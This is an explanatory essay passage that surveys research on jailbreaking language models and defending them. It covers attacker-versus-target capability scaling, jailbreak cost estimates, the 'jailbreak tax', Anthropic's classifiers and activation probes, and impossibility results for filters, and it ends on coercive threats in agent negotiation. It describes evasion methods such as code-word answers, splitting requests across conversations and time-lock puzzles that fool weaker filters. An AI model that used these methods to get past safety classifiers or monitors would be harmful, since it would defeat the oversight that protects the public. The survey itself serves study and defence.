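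More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rate rose almost linearly with their exam scores. They were also harder targets, and attacks became much less successful once the target's score was higher than the attacker's.

Both findings fit into one formula, which uses the logit function:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit of 50% is 0. Higher percentages have positive logits and lower ones have negative logits, and the scale stretches out towards 0% and 100%. If *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* is the target's, the capability gap *δ* and the predicted success rate are

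$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t), \qquad \text{logit}(\text{success rate}) = k\delta + b$$

The coefficient *k* determines how quickly success changes with the gap, and *b* determines the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. A target with strong safeguards has a low *b*. Panfilov and colleagues fitted the two numbers separately for each target. Here is how the formula works with the invented values *k* = 2 and *b* = −0.5:

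| Attacker's score | Target's score | *δ* | *kδ* + *b* | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | −0.98 | −2.46 | 8% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.50 | 38% |
| 80% | 60% | 0.98 | 1.46 | 81% |

The median values in the study were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, which give a success rate of 31% when the two models are equally capable. With these values, we can estimate that if a target's score stayed at 70% while attackers improved from 60% to 85%, their success rate would rise from 17% to 68%. Any deployed model that goes without updates is in this target's position, and so is an AI agent that negotiates with a more capable counterparty.

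Panfilov and colleagues predict the opposite trend for human attackers, who would succeed less and less often because people stay about as capable as they are while models improve. They assume that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam, and by their median formula people would succeed 11% of the time against a target that scores 95%. I would not rely much on predictions this close to the top of the scale. Going from 95% to 99% on the exam changes the gap more than going from 60% to 85%, so a few badly written exam questions could change the forecast considerably. The automated attackers also started afresh with each request, whereas people reuse what worked before.

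An attacker model's success correlated most closely with its scores on the social science parts of the exam, such as psychology, and less closely with its scores in science and technology. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that attacking a chatbot takes some of the same skills as persuading a person. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others.

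They also varied the judge, the model that grades each of the target's replies and reports back to the attacker. A better judge made almost no difference to how many requests got through within 25 tries, but it did matter when only the attempt it ranked highest counted. A good judge is therefore more useful to an attacker who can send only one message than to one who can send 25.

All of the targets were chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, so the formula might not carry over to safety classifiers. If it did, it would suggest that guard models are vulnerable, because they are often much smaller than the models an attacker could use. But developers can train a guard model solely for its job, which is narrower than a chatbot's, so its exam score may be a poor guide to how well it resists attack.

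### Ability or effort

Davies comes close to the opposite conclusion about targets. In a competition run by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, where he works, people attacked models in a variety of situations. More capable models were slightly harder to break, but the relationship was weak. Scores on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, accounted for about a tenth of the variation between models in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).

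Davies thinks safeguards have improved because companies have worked on them, for instance by adding separate classifiers. His team needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. His best evidence comes from a single model, which took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The model was equally capable in both cases, but its developer had put much more work into the biological safeguards.

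In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, by contrast, the target's exam score accounted for most of the variation in how easily targets broke (R² = 0.83). I think both results can be right for three reasons.

The 0.83 figure excludes four early Llama models from Meta, which were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training caused this. So their curve describes targets whose developers put roughly similar effort into safety, and the four exceptions support Davies.

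Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from small open models to OpenAI's o3. A competition between leading models would probably cover a narrower range of ability, and almost any relationship looks weaker over a narrow range. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball much less well among professionals than in the general population.

Finally, the attackers were different. Panfilov and colleagues gave their attackers 25 tries with standard methods, and the strongest attacker scored about 62% on the exam, well below the newest targets. Skilled people who can keep working for hours may find a successful attack on almost any model, whatever its general ability.

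Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Models that have one without the other are therefore useful evidence. FAR.AI tested a recent DeepSeek model for *Security Stress Test* (2026), and low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. One public jailbreak, written for the previous model, still worked unchanged. Together with Davies's comparison within one model, this suggests that general ability protects a target only if its developer has also worked on its safeguards. An attacker's ability seems to help attacks more directly. Davies's figures don't contradict this, because they compare targets, not attackers.

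### What more computing buys

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how much attackers and defenders each gain from using more compute. Their targets were mostly classifiers. They trained language models of many sizes to do six tasks, including detecting spam and judging which of two chatbot answers was less harmful. The attacks added a short string of tokens to each text.

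Before adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, a gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size. Extra computing helped attackers more reliably than extra size helped classifiers, raising the attacks' success rate against models of every size.

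Adversarial training worked well at first. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Howe and colleagues then calculated how much computing an attacker would need to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender did more training. The relationship was roughly

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

where *A* is the attacker's computing, *D* is the defender's, and the exponent *s* was below 1 for every size of model they studied. Suppose *s* is 0.7. When the defender doubles its spending, the attacker has to spend only 1.6 times as much to keep up. After ten doublings, the defender is spending 1,024 times as much as at the start, and the attacker needs 128 times as much. If the attacker has also doubled its spending ten times, it has eight times what it needs.

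The attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models. If that trend continues, a large enough classifier with enough adversarial training could take more resources to attack than to defend, but it would have to be larger than any model in the study.

The exponent leaves out some practical factors. A defender trains a classifier once, while these attackers had to run a new search for every text, which favours the defender unless the attacker finds a universal attack. But the defender has to guess what form the attack will take. Classifiers that had learned to resist strings at the end of a text were not reliably protected against strings at the beginning, whatever the classifier's size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks on chat models by how much computing they require, also finds that larger models are not consistently harder to break.

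Defenders can also have a model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more computation each time. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models that they had not trained against the attacks. On tasks with clear right answers, such as doing a sum while ignoring planted instructions, longer reasoning usually brought the attack success rate close to zero.

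Longer reasoning also made the models harder for people to attack. Forty red-teamers attacked one of the models at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The improvement was not steady, since the averages at the three levels in between were all from 15.6 to 16.8.

More reasoning time did little good when the rule was unclear. In one test, an automated attacker could reword harmful requests however it liked, and it succeeded within a few tries regardless of how long the model reasoned. One rewording turned a request for help hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about online privacy. Zaremba and colleagues argue that the model may not have broken any rule by answering, and they blame the mismatch between the rules and the grading. I think that is fair, but it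 means extra time to apply a rule is of limited use when the rule doesn't settle the case.

Later studies found other conditions that affect whether longer reasoning helps. Wu and Xiang (2025) report in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that it also helps small open models, but makes models easier to attack if the attacker can see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that the benefit is greatest for models that are already robust. An attacker may also be able to get a model to reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, though they note that an operator could watch for unusually short reasoning.

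### The price of a jailbreak

Bounties such as Anthropic's measure resistance in hours of human work, while FAR.AI has started to measure it in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components and built a toolkit that recombined them automatically. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models and calculated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

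| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every area tested, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

A motivated teenager could afford to break the first two. All four are leading commercial models, so the difference again seems to come more from their safeguards than from their general ability. FAR.AI says every weakness it found is of a known type for which defences already exist.

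The $14,000 figure estimates the least an attacker would have to spend using this toolkit, and a different method could be cheaper. FAR.AI deliberately left out some attacks, and its main figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. GPT-5.6 Sol passed this test although it has had at least one universal jailbreak, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention. FAR.AI cautions that passing does not mean a model is secure.

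Other omissions make the attacks look cheaper than they would be. The prices exclude the time and knowledge needed to build the toolkit. An operator that monitors users across many interactions might also close an attacker's account before the search finishes.

FAR.AI's announcement covers only these four models, and companies have released several more since July. Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis have tested some of the newer models, but their measures can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026, this was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 95% against Gemini 4 Neon and 51% against GPT-6.2 Astra. A single success is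 much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces an index that combines a test of refusals under common attacks with four public tests, and also measures how often models answer harmless requests.

A jailbreak's severity depends on more than its cost. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale with criteria similar to those that Anthropic and other companies put forward after the Fable 5 dispute. One criterion is how much capability the attacker gains, which is less if the jailbreak makes the model worse at the task.

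### Ability lost under a jailbreak

Disguising a request can confuse the model that has to answer it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, worked out a way to measure the damage. It is hard to mark a model's instructions for making a bomb, so they trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

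$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy without safeguards} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy without safeguards}}$$

The accuracy figures include only questions that the model agreed to answer, so refusals do not count as wrong answers. Of the eight types of jailbreak, some barely reduced the model's accuracy, while one that heavily rewrote the questions reduced its accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

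Cunningham and colleagues found large losses in capability from attacks that could get past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Its accuracy fell to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%, and the second attack left the model only slightly better than that. An attacker who got past the safeguards this way might receive useless advice. Cunningham and colleagues warned against relying on this loss of capability, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that other attacks could cause a smaller one.

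*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports that warning. The study tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who developed them against deployed safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

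Most of the jailbreaks disguised the question in code, and the weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. More capable models could decode it and answered almost as well as usual. A year earlier, Nikolić and colleagues found no such advantage for more capable models, but they tested older models and different jailbreaks. The newer result is the better guide to current models, although it covers only one company's models.

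In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against deployed classifiers. Zhu and colleagues found that the attack reduced the performance of their most capable model by only about 2%. They recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to make a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.

Jailbroken models still lose some performance on harder tasks. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which takes a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling biology facts. In a preliminary experiment where a version of Opus 4.6 had to carry out a task instead of answering questions, the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that decoding a complicated jailbreak uses some of the capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that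 small mistakes then add up over many steps, but they did not test this.

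## Defences that have raised the cost of attack

Few defences stop a determined attacker outright. A useful defence makes each successful attack take more work, but it usually also requires extra computing or wrongly blocks some harmless text.

### Adversarial training on fixed and fresh attacks

The simplest form of adversarial training is to attack the classifier once, give the successful attacks their correct labels, and train a new version on them. Suppose an attack gets "What a clueless referee" past a classifier by changing "clueless" to "hapless". The retrained classifier learns to flag "hapless", but a new search may find that "luckless" gets past it.

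The alternative is to put the search inside the training loop and repeat it as the classifier's weights change. Bespalov and colleagues, who devised ToxicTrap, write the objective roughly as

$$\min_{F}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(F(x),\,y) + \lambda\, L(F(A(F,x,y)),\,y)\,\big]$$

where *F* is the classifier, *x* a text, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss. *A*(*F*, *x*, *y*) is the altered text that the attack finds against *F*, and *λ* sets how much altered texts count. Because the attack depends on *F*, the altered texts should change whenever the classifier does.

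That takes a lot of computation. ToxicTrap runs the classifier about 49 times per comment, and Bespalov and colleagues had 71,273 toxic comments in their training set, so attacking each one once would take about 3.5 million runs. Repeating this on each of ten passes through the data would take 35 million. Their published procedure instead generates the altered texts once, against the classifier as it was before retraining, and reuses them.

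They then ran new ToxicTrap searches against the retrained classifiers. The last two columns of the table show the average number of queries per attempt divided by the success rate, which is roughly the number of queries needed for each success.

| Classifier | Success rate before | Success rate after | Queries per success before | Queries per success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, toxic or not | 99.3% | 60.3% | 48 | 172 |
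| Comments, several kinds of toxicity | 98.8% | 71.7% | 50 | 127 |
| Tweets, retrained on ToxicTrap | 72.2% | 11.2% | 67 | 669 |
| Tweets, retrained on five other attacks | 72.2% | 6.1% | 67 | 1,281 |

Even fixed examples made attacks take more effort, but attacks on comments still succeeded more than half the time. Attacks may have succeeded more often on comments than on tweets because comments usually have more words to change.

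The last row is limited evidence that training on some attacks protects against unfamiliar ones, because ToxicTrap resembles the five attacks used in that training. Between them, those five drew synonyms from the same set of embeddings as ToxicTrap and swapped in the same kinds of lookalike letters. Retraining on them was also the only retraining that clearly reduced accuracy on ordinary text. The tweet classifier's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.69, while the classifiers retrained on ToxicTrap itself had no drop in F1.

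Redwood Research and Howe and colleagues took a middle course, training over several rounds with new attacks in each. In image research, where training inside the loop is standard, Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls adversarial training the only empirical defence that has held up over time. Even so, the best classifier he cites for one standard set of small photographs classified only 79% of them correctly when an attacker could change each pixel very slightly.

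### Training from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the targets of its 2024 bounty and 2025 demo, also learn partly from manufactured attacks. Anthropic explains that the process starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is acceptable. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many questions and answers about every kind of content they cover. The developers translate some of these into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.

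Sharma and colleagues then train two classifiers on the results, one for questions and one for answers. The answer classifier scores an answer while the model is still writing it, so it can stop the answer partway through. They also include large pools of harmless text in the training data to limit false alarms. When a new kind of attack appears, the developers can revise the rules and generate new training data without waiting to collect real examples.

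Anthropic tested an updated version of the classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

The prompts included attacks designed to get around classifiers, but Anthropic wrote them in advance, so the 4.4% comes from a static test. An attacker who could adapt to the classifiers' responses would probably succeed more often.

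### Judging the answer together with the question

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through harmless material, or have the model answer in code words that a classifier reading only the answer would not recognise. For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot to describe a neighbour but to call him "the soup", and the chatbot replies, "The soup is thick and nobody wants it." The reply looks like a restaurant complaint unless it is read with the question, which shows that it is an insult.

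The successor system, published in January 2026, relies on an exchange classifier, which keeps rescoring the answer in the context of the question as the model writes. In tests, red-teamers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

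To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of the stronger one. The cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the strong classifier, but doesn't refuse any itself. Suppose the strong classifier costs 3 cents per exchange and the cheap one costs 1 cent. Checking 100 exchanges with the strong classifier costs $3. If the cheap one checks all 100 and passes on 10, the total is $1.30. The cheap classifier can have a high false positive rate, because flagging a harmless exchange only sends it for a second check.

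### Reading the model's internal activations

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with something cheaper still. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma\left(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\right)$$

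Here *ψ*<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

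Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a probe has to score the exchange as it unfolds. If an answer turns harmful in its tenth sentence, the nine harmless sentences before it are also labelled harmful, so ordinary training would teach the probe to give harmless openings high scores for harm. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight in training to the places where the probe's harm score is highest. This reduces the influence of harmless openings and gives a lot of influence to high scores in harmless exchanges, which are false alarms. They also average the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word is less likely to cause a flag.

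When the probe is suspicious, the stronger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe's score is 1.0 and the classifier's is −2.0. The combined score is then −0.35, or a 41% probability of harm, compared with 73% from the probe alone. With a threshold of 50%, the stronger classifier would have prevented a false alarm.

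Combining a probe with a separate classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also argues for using internal states, which a guard outside the model can't access. Most companies that rent someone else's model can't access them either, so they can't build a probe.

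Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal states much harder to manipulate than its output. That is plausible for attackers who can see only whether Claude refuses. But an attacker who had the weights of both the model and the probe could use gradient search against the probe directly.

### How much the successor improved

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
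|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifier behind a cheaper one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Exchange classifier behind a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system in the last row and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to Claude Opus 4's computing costs.

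The cost saving is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries are independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and prizes also changed between campaigns. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the version without the probe, but experts working outside the bounty found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

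The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the first generation's 0.38%, a reduction of 87%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the reduction was about a third.

### False alarms at scale

A false positive rate of 0.05% produces 500 false alarms in one million harmless conversations. If the same traffic also includes 20 real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the system flags 18 of them, only 18 of the 518 flagged conversations are real attempts.

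An operator who wants to catch more can lower the threshold. In this invented example, doing so raises the false positive rate to 0.38%:

| Threshold | Real attempts caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 | 500 | 3.5% |
| Lower | 19 of 20 | 3,800 | 0.5% |

The operator catches one more attempt and blocks 3,300 more harmless conversations. Many of those affected would probably be chemists and biology students, since their questions look most like the forbidden ones. The extra catch also may not last, because an attacker who searches for wordings needs more attempts to lower the score a little further, but the same kind of search may still work.

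### Making the search harder

Operators can also make attacks harder without changing the classifier, for example by hiding its scores. ToxicTrap's search depends on these scores and would be much harder if most of its queries returned only "flagged". But an attacker can still develop the attack on a stand-in model, as Gil and colleagues did against Perspective. Hiding scores is also inconvenient for honest developers, who need them to choose a threshold.

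Another defence is to limit how many queries each account can make. At 100 a day, the 256,000 queries of a standard GCG search would take one account seven years. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in 26 days, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get. It does little against ToxicTrap, which needed about 49 queries per comment before the classifier was retrained and could stay under the limit with a single account.

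Watching for probing across many interactions is more promising, because an attacker who searches usually fails many times first. Suppose an operator investigates anyone whose conversations have been flagged five times. If the false positive rate is 0.05% and false alarms are independent, a person who has 1,000 harmless conversations has less than a 0.02% chance of reaching five flags. An attacker who makes 50 attempts, each with a 30% chance of being flagged, will almost certainly reach five. But false alarms may not be independent. A toxicologist, for example, may ask similar questions every day and get flagged repeatedly, so it would be better to investigate before banning anyone.

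Monitoring can also help with attacks that no single message reveals. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that someone can ask for the parts of a harmful program in separate conversations and then assemble them. Each part may be harmless by itself, so a classifier that judges one conversation at a time would be right to let it through. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do. Monitoring requires operators to keep records of people's conversations, which reduces their privacy. Operators also can't monitor an attacker who is practising on a downloaded copy of a guard model.

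### Making harmless input look dangerous

If an operator bans people whose input is flagged, a malicious person may try to get other people flagged. Shi, Yin and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (August 2026) with guard models that check images and text together. They altered harmless pictures too slightly for people to notice, but enough that the guards treated them as unsafe. An attacker could post such pictures online and wait for other people to use them in requests.

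The attacker can't know what those people will write, so the alteration has to work with any text. Shi and colleagues used gradients to move each picture's internal representation towards those of many different unsafe pictures, because matching only one made the attack depend too much on that picture's peculiarities. In tests with simulated users, the attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time, depending on the guard.

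The researchers had the guards' weights, and almost any change to a text is visible to readers, so we can't infer from these figures how often a similar attack would succeed against a text classifier. But text guards do make the same type of mistake, as Pinneri and Louizos found when they rewrote harmless text in unusual styles. Lowering the threshold to stop evasion makes this kind of attack easier, because harmless input then starts closer to the threshold.

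### What the impossibility results show

Several mathematical results limit what any classifier or filter can do. They are easy to overstate because each depends on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

Tramèr studied detectors, which can reject an input as suspicious without classifying it. He proved that detecting altered text is closely related to labelling it correctly, although detection seems easier. A detector that is robust to up to four changed words labels the original text correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version with up to four changes.

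Now suppose a version has two changed words. If the detector accepts it, the label is correct. If the detector rejects it, a search of all the texts within two changes of it will find at least one that the detector accepts, because the original is among them. Any text the search finds is at most four changes from the original, so the detector must label it correctly. The detector and the search together make a classifier that is robust to two changes.

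The search would usually take far too long to run, so the proof doesn't show that a practical detector is as hard to build as a practical classifier, or that either is impossible. The proof also requires a consistent measure of distance between texts, which is hard to define for paraphrases. Its main use is to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Tramèr and other researchers had already broken many of these defences completely.

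One of Glukhov and colleagues' two results about filtering by meaning follows from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. This applies to programs on computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

The other result covers texts of limited length. Suppose a model can apply any code that a user describes, and a filter must forbid any text that the recipient can decode into something forbidden. The sentence "The weather is mild" could then stand for anything. A filter that doesn't know which codes the user knows must either forbid every text or allow every text.

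The result doesn't show how often filters will fail in practice, because real models make mistakes with complicated codes and an exchange classifier may see the user explaining the code. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) acknowledge the same limit for a related theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They prove that, for a model that could produce any text, a guard can be perfect only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. If there is no such algorithm, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many acceptable ones.

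But the theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, because the errors could all be on texts that nobody would ever write. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies based on meaning or effect specify a tolerable error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker. I think this is the most useful practical conclusion from these results, because developers can test a system against such a standard.

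Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that have much less computing time than the model they protect. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message cryptographically. Anyone can create one quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of work. Suppose opening one takes ten seconds and the filter has one second per prompt. The filter can't tell a prompt that hides a harmful instruction from an innocent one, but a model with enough time can open the puzzle and follow the instruction.

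The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, and it shows only that some models cannot be protected this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, since it has to look for puzzles and obey what it finds. However, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that the difference in computing power between filters and models also creates weaknesses in deployed systems.

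Ball and colleagues also prove that filtering a model's answers can be intractable, even for a filter with more computing time than the model. This result depends on a definition of harm that is very hard to compute, so it has little bearing on harms that are easy to recognise. They conclude that safety can't come entirely from filters that have no access to the model's internals. Probes have that access, so the conclusion doesn't cover them, but that doesn't prove they are secure.

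### Late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable systems, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

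We can't tell from that sentence whether the classifiers were missing too many attacks or blocking too many harmless requests. But the standard could rise even if attackers got no better. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken, so an attack that gets past the classifiers will probably yield more useful help from a newer model than from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the January system guarded.

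## What separates a coercive threat from an offer

A rule that helps an AI agent recognise coercive threats is harder to write than Anthropic's rule about mustard and mustard gas. Anthropic's rule works because anyone who knows some chemistry can tell the two apart, but philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about what counts as a coercive threat. On most of their accounts, the same words can be a threat from one sender and an offer from another.

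### Nozick's test

The modern debate began with "Coercion", an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q when all of the following are true:

- P aims to keep Q from doing something.
- P tells Q that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it.
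- Q finds this credible.
- Q doesn't do it, partly to make the consequence less likely.

The same conditions apply when P wants Q to do something, such as pay. On this definition, a threat counts as coercion only if it succeeds. But an agent in a negotiation has to judge whether a message is a threat before deciding how to respond, so its judgment can't depend on whether the threat succeeds.

A salesman also attaches a consequence to a choice, since a customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday. To separate him from a robber, Nozick compares the proposal with a baseline. The usual procedure is to take the outcome that the recipient likes less, which is normally the result of refusing. If *r* is how well off the recipient would be after refusing and *b* is the baseline, then

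$$r < b \;\Rightarrow\; \text{threat}, \qquad r \ge b \;\Rightarrow\; \text{offer}$$

One test counts a proposal as a threat if refusing it leaves the recipient worse off than a baseline, the normal course of events. Someone who refuses a robber gets hurt instead of walking home as usual, whereas someone who refuses a holiday salesman just has no holiday, as before. "Your money or your life" is therefore a threat from a robber, but it could be an offer from a company selling a life-saving drug, because a patient who refuses is no worse off than before. The test also counts "throffers" as threats. This is philosophers' name for proposals that make the recipient better off than the baseline if they comply and worse off if they refuse.

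### What usually happens and what people owe each other

The test is only as clear as the baseline, which Nozick describes as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a man proposes to skip a beating if the man does a certain task. If "normal" means what usually happens, refusing leaves the man no worse off than usual, so the proposal is an offer. If it means what ought to happen, he shouldn't be beaten at all, so refusing leaves him worse off and the proposal is a threat. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers.

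Habit is a poor baseline in less extreme cases too. *Coercion* (2026), a set of lecture notes on Nozick's essay, gives the example of a shop that has sold bread for 10 lira all year and then raises the price. Regular customers are worse off than they expected to be, but a higher price is surely not a threat. Preferences are also a poor baseline in general. Most people would like free electricity, and against that baseline, every notice that the company will cut off customers who don't pay would be a threat.

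In his 1987 book *Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer argued for a moral baseline, which is how well off the recipient ought to be. On his account, a proposal is a threat if the sender says that refusing will leave the recipient below that baseline, often because the sender proposes to violate the recipient's rights. To be coercive, the threat must also leave the recipient no reasonable choice but to give in, so a wrongful but trivial threat is not coercive.

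*Coercion* (Garnett, 2018) adapts a pair of cases from Wertheimer. A private pharmacist asks $50, a reasonable price, for medicine that a customer urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, who is supposed to dispense the same medicine for free, also asks for $50. Both customers pay because they have little choice. Only the second could reasonably demand the money back on the grounds of coercion, because this customer already had a right to the medicine.

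The moral baseline also has problems. People have to agree on who has a right to what before they can agree on what is a threat. If a drowning stranger has no right to an easy rescue, someone could demand a fortune for it without making a threat. Garnett also describes a person who will end a relationship unless their partner, who is desperately in love, leaves a religious community. Nobody has a right to be in a relationship with someone who wants to leave, but many people would call the ultimatum coercive. Garnett answers that "coercion" has two meanings. One is a way of wronging people, and the other is a way of subjecting them to someone else's will that is bad for them even when it violates no right.

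In *Coercive Wage Offers*, David Zimmerman defends a baseline that doesn't depend on rights. He argues that people condemn coercion because they see it as undermining freedom. He imagines an employer who offers islanders starvation wages while preventing them from building boats to leave. The wages are better than nothing, but Zimmerman's baseline is what the islanders could get if the employer weren't interfering.

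Wertheimer accepts that different questions may call for different baselines. For a negotiating agent, one practical question is whether giving in will encourage more messages of the same kind, which game theory covers more fully than moral philosophy does.

### Schelling's test

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) considers whether the sender would want to carry out the threat. A shop that promises to cut its prices if a competitor does is only describing its own incentives, because it would want to cut them anyway. But a driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way has no reason to do it, even after another driver refuses to yield, because ramming would damage both cars.

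The driver making the threat hopes it will work without being carried out. But it will work only if the other driver believes it, so the first driver has to find a way to commit to carrying it out. Schelling suggests staking a reputation on it, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. A threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, so making it larger doesn't leave the driver worse off. A threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe.

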